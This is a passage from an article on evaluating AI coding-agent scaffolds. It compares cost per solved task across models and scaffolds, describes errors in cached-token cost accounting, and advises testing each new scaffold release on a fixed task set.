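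The differences can also be moderate. The Belgian research institute imec, in *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, found that a solved task cost from $0.35 to $0.70 depending on the combination of model and scaffold. In Dan and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. A designer therefore has to measure a scaffold's cost with the intended model.

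### Errors in the cost data

Cost figures need checking as much as pass rates do. In the flight-delay experiment, the same job cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, at list prices and with the same model and provider. Most of the difference came from how much input the provider served from its cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe another study in which Claude Code got almost no cached input through a particular gateway (a service that passes requests to model providers), while other scaffolds got 56% to 85% of their input from the cache. This gap may come from the combination of scaffold, gateway and provider, so it could disappear with a different gateway or provider.

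Arjmandi's first cost figures were wrong because his software misread the usage records. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. However, 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to, the ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it isn't clear whether deepagents or Anthropic's scaffold was cheaper.

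A scaffold should log the new input tokens, cached input tokens, output tokens and price of every call. A sudden fall in the cached share of input usually means that something near the start of the input has changed, such as a timestamp or the order of the tools. The logged prices should add up to the provider's bill.

### Testing each new version

Popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day, according to a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. The study tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, although token use nearly doubled. In a similar check with Claude Opus 5, Liu and Han found that a version of Claude Code from a year earlier solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, while the newer version solved 35 or 36. The older version cost 44% as much to run, largely because it left extended reasoning off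 by default.

A team that depends on a scaffold can keep a fixed set of its own tasks and run both the old and new versions on them before upgrading. A few dozen tasks are enough to find a jump in cost or a serious fault, such as unreadable tool calls, but too few to confirm a gain of two or three points in pass rate. A claimed gain of that size is therefore a weak reason to pay twice as much.
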